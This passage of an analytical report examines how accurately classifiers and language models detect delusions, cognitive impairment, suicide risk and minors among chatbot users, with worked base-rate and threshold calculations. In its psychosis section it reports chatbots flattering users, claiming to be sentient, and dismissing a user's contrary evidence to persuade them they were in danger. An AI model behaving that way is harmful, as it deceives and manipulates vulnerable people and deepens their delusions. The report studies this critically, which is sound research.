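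The team checked the model on 560 messages, 20 for each code. For each code, the model had marked ten of the messages as matches, and the other ten were random. Three team members judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.613, and the model's agreement with the majority was 0.566.

| Code | Model and human majority | Humans with one another |
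|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.800 | 0.856 |
| User reports a mental health diagnosis | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| User raises metaphysical themes | 0.528 | 0.487 |
| User implies the chatbot is sentient | 0.423 | 0.341 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 0.400 | 0.529 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 0.886 | 0.792 |
| Chatbot shows delusional thinking | 0.490 | 0.600 |
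| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 0.237 | 0.167 |

Agreement is high when the message states something outright, such as "I have no one to talk to", and much lower when the reader has to judge whether the writer really believes what they wrote. For delusional thinking, the model found 8 of the 10 messages that most human readers had marked, but also marked 4 that they had not. With only 20 messages per code, a couple of different answers would change these figures considerably.

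The overall check probably overstates the model's sensitivity. The model found 96% of the messages that the humans marked, but half of the sample was messages it had already selected, so there were few chances to find ones it had missed. In the random half, it found 19 of 25 (76%). It also marked 30 messages in that half that most of the humans had not, so only 39% of its marks there were correct. These figures combine all 28 codes.

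The model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional, even though the researchers had included only logs that showed evidence of delusions. If the model's labels are right, most of these users' messages contained no delusional thinking. Nearly a third of the messages came from one person, so the percentage for a typical user could be quite different.

Every log in the study showed delusions, so the study can't show how often the same codes would appear in the logs of people without delusions. Moore and colleagues say their codes are not meant to classify a chat log as delusional. They recommend using the model only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

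### Tests that score the reply

Many psychosis benchmarks test how a chatbot responds rather than whether it can identify who is unwell. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, notes that none of the earlier tests it reviews used real conversations between users and chatbots. Several of those tests found that models confirmed or reinforced simulated users' delusions, but this doesn't show whether the models failed to recognise the delusions or recognised them and agreed anyway.

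Some tests do not require the judging model to recognize psychosis. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the judging model's instructions state that the user is having hallucinations or delusions. The judge checks, among other things, whether the reply endorses the false belief and whether it calls the user psychotic or delusional. A good reply does neither, so it may show no sign that the chatbot noticed the symptoms.

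OpenAI has a written guide (its "taxonomy") that describes signs of psychosis and mania, less severe signs such as an isolated delusion, and good and bad replies. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the guide in 92% of its replies, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The improvement is therefore in replies to known problem cases, and the results don't show the sensitivity or specificity of detecting an unwell user.

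The clinicians' 71 to 77% agreement comes from a review of more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected these percentages for chance. If each clinician had called half the replies desirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the corrected agreement would be about 0.42 to 0.54. A less even split would make it lower. The range also covers suicide and emotional reliance, so agreement on psychosis alone could be anywhere within it.

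OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of these rare conversations means accepting some false positives. But it did not publish how many correct and incorrect flags its system produces, which an outsider would need to judge the detector.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. Its researchers trained a classifier to score how delusional a text sounds, using 3,000 Reddit posts, half from communities they associated with delusions and half from others. Two people read and labelled 100 of the posts, and their labels matched the community labels 80% of the time, which suggests that about one community label in five was wrong. A classifier trained this way can learn to recognise a forum's usual topics as easily as signs of illness. The Verily filter's result for psychosis has a related weakness, because language models wrote the test messages.

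Records from patients avoid some of this uncertainty. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) describes a system in which several language models label delusional content in diaries from people with delusions. The labels cover the theme of a belief, the feelings it causes and what the person does about it, because these help show how serious it is. Since the diarists were already known to have delusions, the diaries are better suited to tracking changes in symptoms than to finding unwell people among a chatbot's users.

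### Beliefs that only look delusional

A fair test would include people who write strange things for ordinary reasons, such as religious belief. "God told me to leave my job" might be unremarkable in one congregation and alarming in another. Moore and colleagues told their model to exclude commonly held beliefs, including astrology and common religions, even if the beliefs might be false. This protects members of large faiths better than members of small ones. A clinician unsure about a belief can ask the person's family or religious community whether they share it, but a classifier has only the text.

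Moore and colleagues also excluded fiction, such as a story character's claim to have designed a device that produces more energy than it uses. A user who sincerely believes the same claim may be deluded. The researchers revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Even a perfect rule for fiction would cause problems, because one participant started by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A detector that ignored the stories might miss the beginning of the delusion, but one that flagged them would also flag a great many writers.

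Philosophical speculation is just as difficult to classify. A student might write that consciousness is present in all matter, as some philosophers argue. Moore and colleagues' code for metaphysical themes would probably match that message, and their code for treating the chatbot as sentient includes questions such as "Do you feel angry?". A student could write messages that match both codes without believing anything unusual. The separate code for delusional thinking requires genuine belief, but as the agreement figures show, readers often disagree about whether a message meets that requirement.

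Unusual claims can also be true. Consider a woman who writes, "He knows where I am before I tell anyone. I think he's listening through my phone." She may have a persecutory delusion, or a former partner may have installed tracking software. Her message would read the same either way, and only evidence from outside the chat, such as an examination of the phone, could show which is true. Under the judging instructions in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, a response is at fault if it endorses the idea that the user is in danger or under surveillance. That rule is reasonable in a test where every user is psychotic, but a chatbot that learned to apply it generally would fail a woman who really was being tracked.

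Some styles of writing can mislead a detector too. An autistic person may write at great length about one subject and use private terms for it, which could resemble an elaborate delusion. A person with ADHD may change the subject several times in a paragraph, which could resemble disorganised thought or the racing ideas of mania. A clinician would ask whether the person has always written like this, since psychosis and mania usually involve a change. A system could make a similar comparison if it kept a history of the account, but not if it scored one conversation at a time.

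### When the chatbot agrees

A single message rarely contains enough to decide between these explanations. "They can hear everything I think" could be a delusion, a song lyric or a complaint from someone who talks to themselves and has thin walls. Later messages may show whether the writer means it, how long they have believed it and what they plan to do. The model in the chat log study was given only three earlier messages for context, so it could have mistaken a story for a belief if the user had set up the story fifty messages before.

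Longer conversations provide more evidence, but the chatbot has helped to create it. Moore and colleagues found flattery or similar agreement in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 21.2%, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. This second figure is somewhat reliable because the model and the human readers agreed well on which messages to label this way. If a user says that a chatbot is alive after it has said so, the user may be deluded, or may have believed a false statement from a product they trusted.

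Agreement also makes it harder to tell whether a belief is a delusion, which is defined by its resistance to contrary evidence. A chatbot that endorses a theory gives the user no reason to abandon it, so the transcript can't show whether the user would. In one of the logs, the user did bring contrary evidence from articles and people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A detector might flag the user's later fear as persecutory, even though the user had earlier considered evidence against the belief, as a clinician would hope.

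Reading only the user's messages would not solve the problem. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into new conversations. A detector would find the chatbot's mystical language in the user's messages. It would also be unable to interpret short replies that depend on context. "Yes, I always knew" is harmless after a remark about the weather, but worrying after the chatbot has told the user that they were chosen to save humanity.

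## How well cognitive impairment can be detected

Dementia changes how people use language, so a detector can use word choice and sentence structure as well as what someone writes about. In recent tests, language models recognised about 80% of people with dementia from a transcript of each person describing one picture aloud. Mild impairment is harder to detect, especially in free conversation. No published study appears to have tested a detector on ordinary typed conversations with an AI assistant and compared its flags with clinical diagnoses.

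Dementia is a decline in memory, language or reasoning severe enough to disrupt daily life, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a decline greater than expected for someone's age and education that still leaves them able to manage everyday activities on their own.

### What changes in language, and what typing hides

Someone with Alzheimer's disease who cannot find the word "kettle" may write "the thing" instead. *A longitudinal multi-modal dataset for dementia monitoring and diagnosis* links dementia to a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and less information. In dialogue, it also links dementia to empty phrases and disruptive changes of topic. *Talk2Me* cites a study of 121 older adults in which those with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble finding words, and revised and repeated themselves more. *Using a Discourse Task to Explore Semantic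 Ability* reports that the language difficulties in mild cognitive impairment (MCI) mostly concern meaning. A detector that looks for broken grammar would therefore probably miss many people with MCI.

Researchers can measure some of these changes by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "I put the kettle on the hob" has six different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.86. "I put the thing on the other thing" has six out of eight, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because people reuse common words, so it can't fairly compare a short message with a long one. Brunet's index is less affected by length, so Ntracha, Iakovakis and colleagues also used it in *Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Natural Language and Touchscreen Typing Processing* (2020). The index is W raised to the power V^(−0.165), where W is the number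 of words and V is the number of different words. A lower value means a richer vocabulary.

As with psychosis, some signs of cognitive impairment are audible but don't appear in text. In the recordings analysed in *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2026), people with dementia averaged about 70 words a minute and healthy people about 100. *Artificial Intelligence for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reports 83.3% accuracy for a model that used only the words in one set of recordings, and 89.6% for a second model that also had information about pauses. The models differed in other ways, so pauses may not explain the whole gap.

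People also pause when they type, but a chat transcript does not record the pauses. Ntracha and colleagues describe an earlier study of older adults typing on computers, some with very early signs of cognitive decline. Classification was 60% accurate using language features, 68.6% using keystroke timing, and 77.1% using both. Spelling correction can also hide mistakes, and predictive text can supply a word the person was struggling to find.

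Dictation removes pauses and can introduce errors. In tests by Taherinezhad and colleagues, the transcription software produced an unrelated transcript for one healthy person and no transcript for another. GPT-4o classified both people as impaired.

Chat also makes repetition harder to interpret. A user who asks the same question three times may have forgotten the answer or may want a better one.

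### Describing a picture

Much of the research uses recordings of people describing the Cookie Theft picture, in which a boy steals biscuits while a sink overflows. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ADReSS challenge, which gave research teams the same set of these recordings to compare their methods. According to *Beyond surface form* (2025), the recordings date from 1983 to 1988 and come from 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without. The organisers balanced the groups by age and gender so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising older voices. The test set contained only 48 recordings, so one extra correct answer raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

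A successor, ADReSSo, did not supply manual transcripts, so teams had to use the audio or transcribe it automatically (*Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, 2021). In a harder test, presented in *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023), teams trained their systems on English descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture and tested them on Greek descriptions of a different picture, a lion with a cub. A detector that had learned that people with dementia often leave out the overflowing sink in the Cookie Theft picture could not use that pattern on the Greek descriptions, or in a chat. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (2024) extends this kind of assessment to Chinese.

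Taherinezhad and colleagues tested recent language models on ADReSSo recordings of 35 people with dementia and 36 without. The first two models in the table used only transcripts and had been fine-tuned on other recordings from the set. The last two had no such fine-tuning but received the audio as well as the transcripts. Their counts are calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Model | People with dementia found, of 35 | Healthy people wrongly flagged, of 36 |
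|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, fine-tuned | 28 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, no training | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, no training | 15 | 6 |

GPT-4o mini flagged almost all of the 71 people as impaired, including everyone with dementia. Its F1 score for the impaired group was 0.70, only slightly above the 0.66 it would have scored by flagging everyone. An operator that simply asked a general-purpose model whether a user seemed impaired could therefore get very poor results. As with distress, the model could miss vulnerable users or flag people wrongly.

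The best model in the study, a small fine-tuned LLaMA, had an F1 score of 0.83. *LLMCARE* reports almost the same score on ADReSSo for a system based on BERT, a much older language model, which outperformed newer and larger ones. With test sets this small, a modest improvement would be difficult to detect, but there is no sign of a large one. Small datasets can also easily mislead. In *LLMCARE*, a detector based on hand-designed language measures scored 0.81 in validation but only 0.67 on the test recordings.

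The two fine-tuned models' 80% sensitivity was measured on people whose impairment varied widely in severity. The impaired group averaged about 19 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, compared with 29 for the healthy group. A score of 19 is usually associated with moderate dementia, but individual scores in the impaired group ranged from 5 to 27. Sensitivity may well be above 80% for moderate dementia and below it for the mildest cases, but the published totals are not broken down by severity.

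### Mild impairment

*A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer's disease detection* found an average accuracy of 89% for Alzheimer's disease and 82% for mild cognitive impairment (MCI). *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) combined results from dozens of speech studies and estimated a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77% for MCI.

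The studies behind those estimates had very different results. Sensitivity was 44% in one and 89% in another, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular detector would perform. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless found no variation beyond chance in their statistical test, probably because they calculated each study's margin of error in an unusual way.

Many of the studies also used tasks that strain memory or word-finding, such as recalling a story or naming as many animals as possible. In one study of 16 people with MCI and 16 without, only story recall distinguished the groups, while describing a picture, telling a story and explaining a procedure did not. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that the task matters, and ordinary chatbot requests, such as asking for a recipe, don't test memory the way story recall does.

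Taherinezhad and colleagues report a better result from the Delaware dataset, which contains recordings of 99 people with MCI and 106 without. Fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.82, higher than its 0.79 for dementia on ADReSSo. This doesn't show that MCI is easier to detect, because the Delaware participants described three pictures, retold *Cinderella* and explained a procedure, and each person's classification was a majority vote across these tasks. The test set also contained only 41 people.

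### Conversations closer to chat

The I-CONECT trial recorded free-flowing conversation from people with clinical diagnoses. Socially isolated adults aged 75 and over had half-hour video chats with trained staff four times a week, on set themes such as historical events and hobbies. Neurologists and neuropsychologists agreed on each diagnosis, and the trial excluded people with dementia.

In *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026) used the first week of chats from 39 participants, 22 of whom had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Their best system combined voice, words and demographic details. Its area under the curve for MCI was 0.69, where 0.5 would be guessing. The result was 0.77 when the label was a clinical rating of very mild problems in daily life. The two labels differed for nine of the 39 people, so a detector's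 apparent accuracy depends partly on which label the researchers use.

*Changes in Conversational Pattern as a Clinical Trial Outcome* (Chen, Wu and Dodge, 2025) used the same trial to test a measure of conversational patterns called semantic noise. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) averaged 2.09 and healthy people 1.87, a statistically significant difference. But scores varied widely within each group. If they followed a bell curve in each, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify only about 63% of people correctly.

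Talking to a machine gives similar results. In *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots*, everyday conversations with a robot identified people with MCI with up to 68% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Part of that accuracy came from knowing the speakers' ages. Adding age to one set of speech measures raised accuracy from 57% to 66%, so a service that does not know its users' ages might do worse. *CognoSpeak* (2025) reports a much better result, an F1 score of 0.873 for dementia and MCI combined, but its virtual agent interviews people remotely and asks them to do memory tests, word-naming tasks and the Cookie Theft description.

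Ntracha and colleagues asked 10 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and seven without it to use a phone to type up to four short texts each, such as a message to a friend or an account of their day. Language measures distinguished the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.76. But the participants had to turn autocorrect off, and the researchers corrected spelling before the analysis. Half of the MCI group also had minimal to mild depression, while none of the comparison group did, so the measures may partly have detected depression.

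*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) perhaps comes closest to studying an ordinary chatbot conversation. A chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 and over by text about their work, families and daily lives. The researchers tested 18 ways of using a language model to predict each person's answer to "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" The best was right for 23 of the 31 people in the test set (74%), and the worst was right for 48%. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 65%.

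Even this modest result may be too favourable, because Gautam and colleagues chose the best method after seeing the test results. The chatbot also asked some people directly whether they had trouble following conversations or finding their way around familiar places, so a model could repeat what they had said about themselves. The best model explained only about 6% of the variation in performance on a timed letter-comparison task, but up to 19% of the variation in answers to questionnaires about perceived decline. The interviews seem to have revealed more about how people saw their own thinking than about how they performed on a test.

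None of these studies shows how often a detector running on ordinary chats would be right. A company could reasonably say its system recognises language associated with dementia, but to claim a sensitivity or specificity for detecting impaired users, it would need data from people who agreed to share their ordinary chats and be assessed by a clinician.

### What can look like impairment

| Cause | Possible effect on messages | What may help tell it apart from dementia |
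|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Slips and unfinished sentences | Improves after rest |
| Alcohol | Muddled or repetitive writing | Clears within hours |
| A sedating medicine | Slow, vague replies | Began with a new medicine or dose |
| Delirium | Sudden confusion that comes and goes | Starts within hours or days |
| Low literacy | Simple sentences and unusual spelling | Has been present for years |
| A second language | Limited vocabulary and missing words | The person writes fluently in their first language |
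| Aphasia | Wrong or missing words | Often follows a stroke, and reasoning may be intact |
| A small phone keyboard | Very short messages with typing errors | The person writes more fully on a computer |

A chatbot would usually have to ask about these causes, because users seldom mention them. The most urgent one to recognise is delirium, a sudden confusion that often results from an infection or a medicine and needs prompt medical attention. People with dementia are especially prone to it. A system that mistook sudden confusion for lasting impairment and responded by simplifying its replies could miss an emergency.

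Some of these causes can affect the reference label as well as the text. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen-And-Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports that only 52.5% of a group of cognitively healthy people from UK ethnic minorities passed a widely used cognitive test, and that pass rates were lower among those with less education and those with weaker English.

### Comparing people with their own past

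Comparing someone's writing with their own earlier writing can rule out long-standing causes of a low score, such as little schooling. Suppose healthy adults average 50 on a vocabulary measure, with a standard deviation of 10. A retired teacher usually scores 70, and her monthly scores vary with a standard deviation of 4. If she falls to 55, she is still above the general average but nearly four standard deviations below her own. A man who has always scored 35 because he left school early would look worse than she does when compared with the general average, although his score has not changed.

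Studies of novelists have used this kind of comparison. *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis* describes research on Iris Murdoch, who had Alzheimer's disease. Her last novel differed consistently from her earlier ones in variety and choice of words, but very little in sentence structure. *A Diary-Based Study of Language Use During Cognitive Decline* (Pabst and Tagliamonte, 2020) analysed one person's diary entries from age 60 to 91. The diarist had often left out the subject of a sentence, as in "Made cranberry muffins", but did this much less often as their cognition declined. Without the earlier entries, a detector might have treated the complete sentences as a sign of health.

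*Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls* suggests that everyday conversation may reveal changes that formal tasks miss. Over two years, the coherence and variety of language in phone calls declined more in people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's disease than in healthy people, while monologues recorded in a laboratory showed no significant decline. Only two people in the sleep disorder group developed MCI, so the study provides little evidence about detecting it in an individual.

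To make such comparisons, a service would need months or years of a user's messages, preferably starting before any decline. Modeling individual speakers can take a lot of material. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) modeled only the five people with the most sessions, out of about 70 participants in I-CONECT. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, so as of October 2026 no user has a four-year history with it. Many users have also written very little.

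The history would also have to be comparable over time. Someone who switches from a laptop to a phone, starts dictating, or learns that a chatbot understands short commands may seem to lose vocabulary. Sharing an account could hide a decline or create the appearance of one. A service could store monthly measurements instead of messages, but it would still be profiling healthy users, and it would have no text to reanalyse if the method changed. Depression, a stroke or a new medicine can also alter someone's writing, so a change alone does not identify the cause.

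### Impaired language and the capacity to decide

Even a correct flag for cognitive impairment does not show that someone is unable to make a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. Capacity can vary by decision and from day to day. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose who should look after her money but not to compare two complicated investments.

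How well someone writes can be a misleading sign of how well they can make a decision. After a stroke, a man with aphasia might write "house no sell, daughter yes" and know exactly what he wants. Another man might discuss a loan in fluent paragraphs but forget the repayment terms within minutes. A detector based on vocabulary and grammar would be more likely to flag the first man, although the second may need more help with his decision.

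People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) can, by definition, manage everyday activities independently, so a cognitive impairment flag is especially weak evidence about their capacity. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI tools for health and companionship. The label "cognitive impairment" covers both the 31 who took part directly and the 14 whose carers were interviewed on their behalf.

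If a user wants to transfer money or stop taking a medicine, a chatbot could ask them to explain the choice and its likely consequences in their own words. Their answer would be more relevant to that decision than a general impairment score. However, a user could copy the answer from earlier in the chat, and a person with aphasia might understand more than they could write. A formal assessment of capacity would still require someone to talk to the person, adapt the explanation and check what they had understood. Shorter replies may help some users, but giving them to everyone flagged as possibly impaired could be condescending to those who don't need them.

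## Base rates, thresholds and the price of each error

Vulnerable people are rarer on most services than in test data, so a detector's flags will usually be wrong more often in use than in testing. An operator can calculate the share of wrong flags from the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of vulnerability among users.

### From test accuracy to correct flags

Suppose a service screens a large number of messages, and a share b of them show the vulnerability. The detector correctly flags a share of all messages equal to sensitivity × b. The remaining messages make up a share 1 − b, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the correct flags divided by all flags:

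PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

If 10% of users are minors, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

The calculation is often easier in odds. The odds that a flag is correct are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). In this example the ratio is 8, so a flag moves the odds from 1:9 to 8:9. On a service where one user in a hundred is a minor, the same flag would move them from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%.

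For suicide, psychosis and mania, OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 suggest much lower base rates.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The two figures for suicide risk use different definitions. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For messages, it also counted implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, so the share of users meeting that wider definition would presumably exceed 0.15%. Adding the two rows would double-count users who show signs of both.

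OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, and calculated that it meant more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT had 900 million users. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users above one billion, which would mean more than 1.5 million people at the same rate.

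If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a million messages include 500 that do. The Verily crisis filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 on its developers' own test messages. At those rates, it would flag 495 of the 500, along with 0.8% of the other 999,500, or about 8,000, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. On NVIDIA's mental health messages, the filter's specificity was 0.859. At that level, it would wrongly flag about 141,000 messages in a million, and about 0.35% of its flags would be correct.

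Even the 6% is uncertain, because Nelson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.984 to 0.996 for the higher specificity, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from 3% to 11%. The lowest base rate in their projections is 0.5%, ten times OpenAI's figure for messages. At that rate, 38% of flags would be correct at the higher specificity and 3.4% at the lower one. The filter also looks for other crises, such as abuse and eating disorders, so some of the 8,000 messages would be genuine cases of those.

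Psychosis and mania are even harder to detect accurately. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of either, and it compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that rare. In a million messages, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 would find 99 of the 100 that show these signs and wrongly flag about 8,000 others, so about 1.2% of its flags would be correct.

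When cases are this rare, improving sensitivity barely changes the share of flags that are correct. If the Verily filter caught all 500 suicidal messages instead of 495, the share would stay at about 6%. Halving its false positive rate from 0.8% to 0.4% would raise the share to 11%. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 2,000. Verily's test had 900 harmless messages, too few to confirm such a low rate even if the filter had flagged none of them. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 harmless messages with no false flags.

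A second check can greatly raise the share of correct flags. Suppose a language model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity re-examined everything the filter flagged. If its errors were independent of the filter's, it would keep about 446 of the 495 correct flags but only 400 of the 8,000 false ones, so 53% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the two would share many errors, because the same alarming phrases would trigger both.

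Minors are much more common than users in crisis, but adjusting for their base rate still makes a large difference. In the Chinese benchmark of implied age, where half the speakers were minors, 94% of the structured system's flags were correct, compared with 83% for the directly prompted model. If both had the same sensitivity and specificity on a service with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, the results would be as follows.

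| System | Minors flagged, of 100 | Adults flagged, of 900 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured system | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| Same language model, prompted directly | 88 | 161 | 35% |

Sensitivity and specificity may change with the population. The benchmark's adults resemble teenagers, so the structured system might wrongly flag only 2% of ordinary adults instead of 6%, and 83% of its flags would then be correct. If the rate stayed at 6% but half of real minors left no clues to their age and the system missed them all, only about 45% of its flags would be correct. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* advises against using the system's output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and recommends human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases.

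### When a detector measures the base rate

A company usually learns how common a vulnerability is among its users by running a detector on their conversations. The share it flags, called the apparent rate, includes false positives and leaves out false negatives:

apparent rate = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

Solving this for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

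b = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania were the share of users its system flagged, and the system had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995. These two values are assumptions, since OpenAI has published neither, and other values would give very different results. The true rate would then be (0.0007 − 0.0005) / 0.8995, or about 0.02%. Among a million users, the system would flag 700, of whom about 500 would have no signs of psychosis or mania.

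| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate behind an apparent 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9993 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9995 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.12% |

The true rate could therefore be well below or above the published one. If specificity were lower than 0.9993, the formula would give a negative rate, so at least one assumption would have to be wrong. OpenAI may have already corrected its estimates, for instance by having people review a sample of flags, but it does not say so.

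False positives can also distort trends. If the system's specificity improved from 0.9995 to 0.9999 while the true rate stayed at 0.02%, the apparent rate would fall from 0.07% to 0.03%, and the company might conclude that fewer of its users were unwell. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers this low.

A measured rate can also depend heavily on definitions. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis for clinicians, describes a study in which McBain and colleagues used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. The rate was 0.21% when a conversation counted only if an identifiable real person was seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when any mental health content counted. McBain and colleagues propose reporting crises, requests for clinical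 help and everyday emotional conversation separately.

The classifier's errors make even these rates doubtful. On 370 human-labelled conversations, it had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 67%. At 95% specificity, it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, which is more than either measured rate. Its specificity across the whole collection must therefore have been higher than in the labelled sample, perhaps by chance or because the sample contained more difficult cases. If its specificity was 97%, the true rate behind the measured 4.90% would be about 2.3%. A measured rate of 0.21% would require a specificity of at least 99.79%, and a few hundred labelled conversations are too few to establish that.

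An operator also cannot take the base rate from a benchmark. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench tests how models reply in 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Its developers caution that the mix of topics does not reflect how often each comes up in ChatGPT. If emergencies were that common, about 98% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct at its higher specificity, compared with 6% at OpenAI's estimated rate for suicidal messages.

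### Setting the threshold by cost

A detector can be useful even if few of its flags are correct, depending on what each flag triggers. If 6% of flags are correct, there are about 16 wrong flags for every correct one. That may be acceptable if each flag shows a banner with a helpline number, but much less so if each one locks an account.

Suppose a user has a probability p of being vulnerable. Let C_FP be the cost of giving the response to someone who doesn't need it, and C_FN the extra harm from withholding it from someone who does. Flagging the user has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

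p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors. If an operator judges a miss to be 200 times worse than a needless banner, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If it judges a miss to be 10 times worse than wrongly restricting an account, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a mistaken response would do twice as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 67%.

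Whether a flag from the Verily filter justifies action depends on the response. At the higher specificity, a flagged message has about a 6% chance of being a genuine case, which is well above the 0.5% needed for a banner but below the 9% needed for a restriction. At the lower specificity, the chance is 0.35%, or about 287 needless banners for every useful one, so even the banner would do more harm than good by the operator's own standard.

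Suppose 10% of users are under 18 and a miss is 10 times worse than a wrongful restriction. A user about whom the operator knows nothing is then already above the 9% threshold, so under this rule the operator should restrict every account until something suggests that the user is an adult. Fairly weak evidence would be enough, such as a clue that is 20% more common among adults than among minors. If only 5% of users were minors, the same view of the errors would favour the adult version by default. Two companies that agree about how bad each error is could therefore adopt opposite defaults because they have different users.

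An operator can also use its threshold to calculate how much worse it treats one kind of error than the other. A company that alerts a parent whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5% implicitly treats a miss as 19 times worse than a needless alert. If it thinks that ratio is too high or too low, it should change the threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

People who disagree about the cost ratio can still compare detectors by calculating net benefit, a measure from medical statistics. It gives credit for each correct flag and subtracts a penalty for each false one:

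net benefit = correct flags / N − (false flags / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people screened and t is the threshold probability. The factor t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so when a miss is 10 times worse than a needless response, 10 false flags cancel out one correct flag. The result is the number of correct flags per person screened that would be equally valuable if there were no false flags.

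In the group of 1,000 users that includes 100 minors, the structured system correctly flags 90 minors and wrongly flags 56 adults. If missing a minor is 10 times worse than wrongly restricting an adult, the 56 false flags do as much harm as about 6 misses, which leaves a net benefit of 85 minors per 1,000 users. The table compares this with the net benefit of the directly prompted model and of restricting everyone, for different judgements of how bad a miss is. Restricting nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every case.

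| A miss, compared with a wrongful restriction | Threshold | Structured system | Direct prompt | Restrict everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times worse | 1% | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| 10 times worse | 9% | 85 | 72 | 10 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 35 | −73 | −800 |

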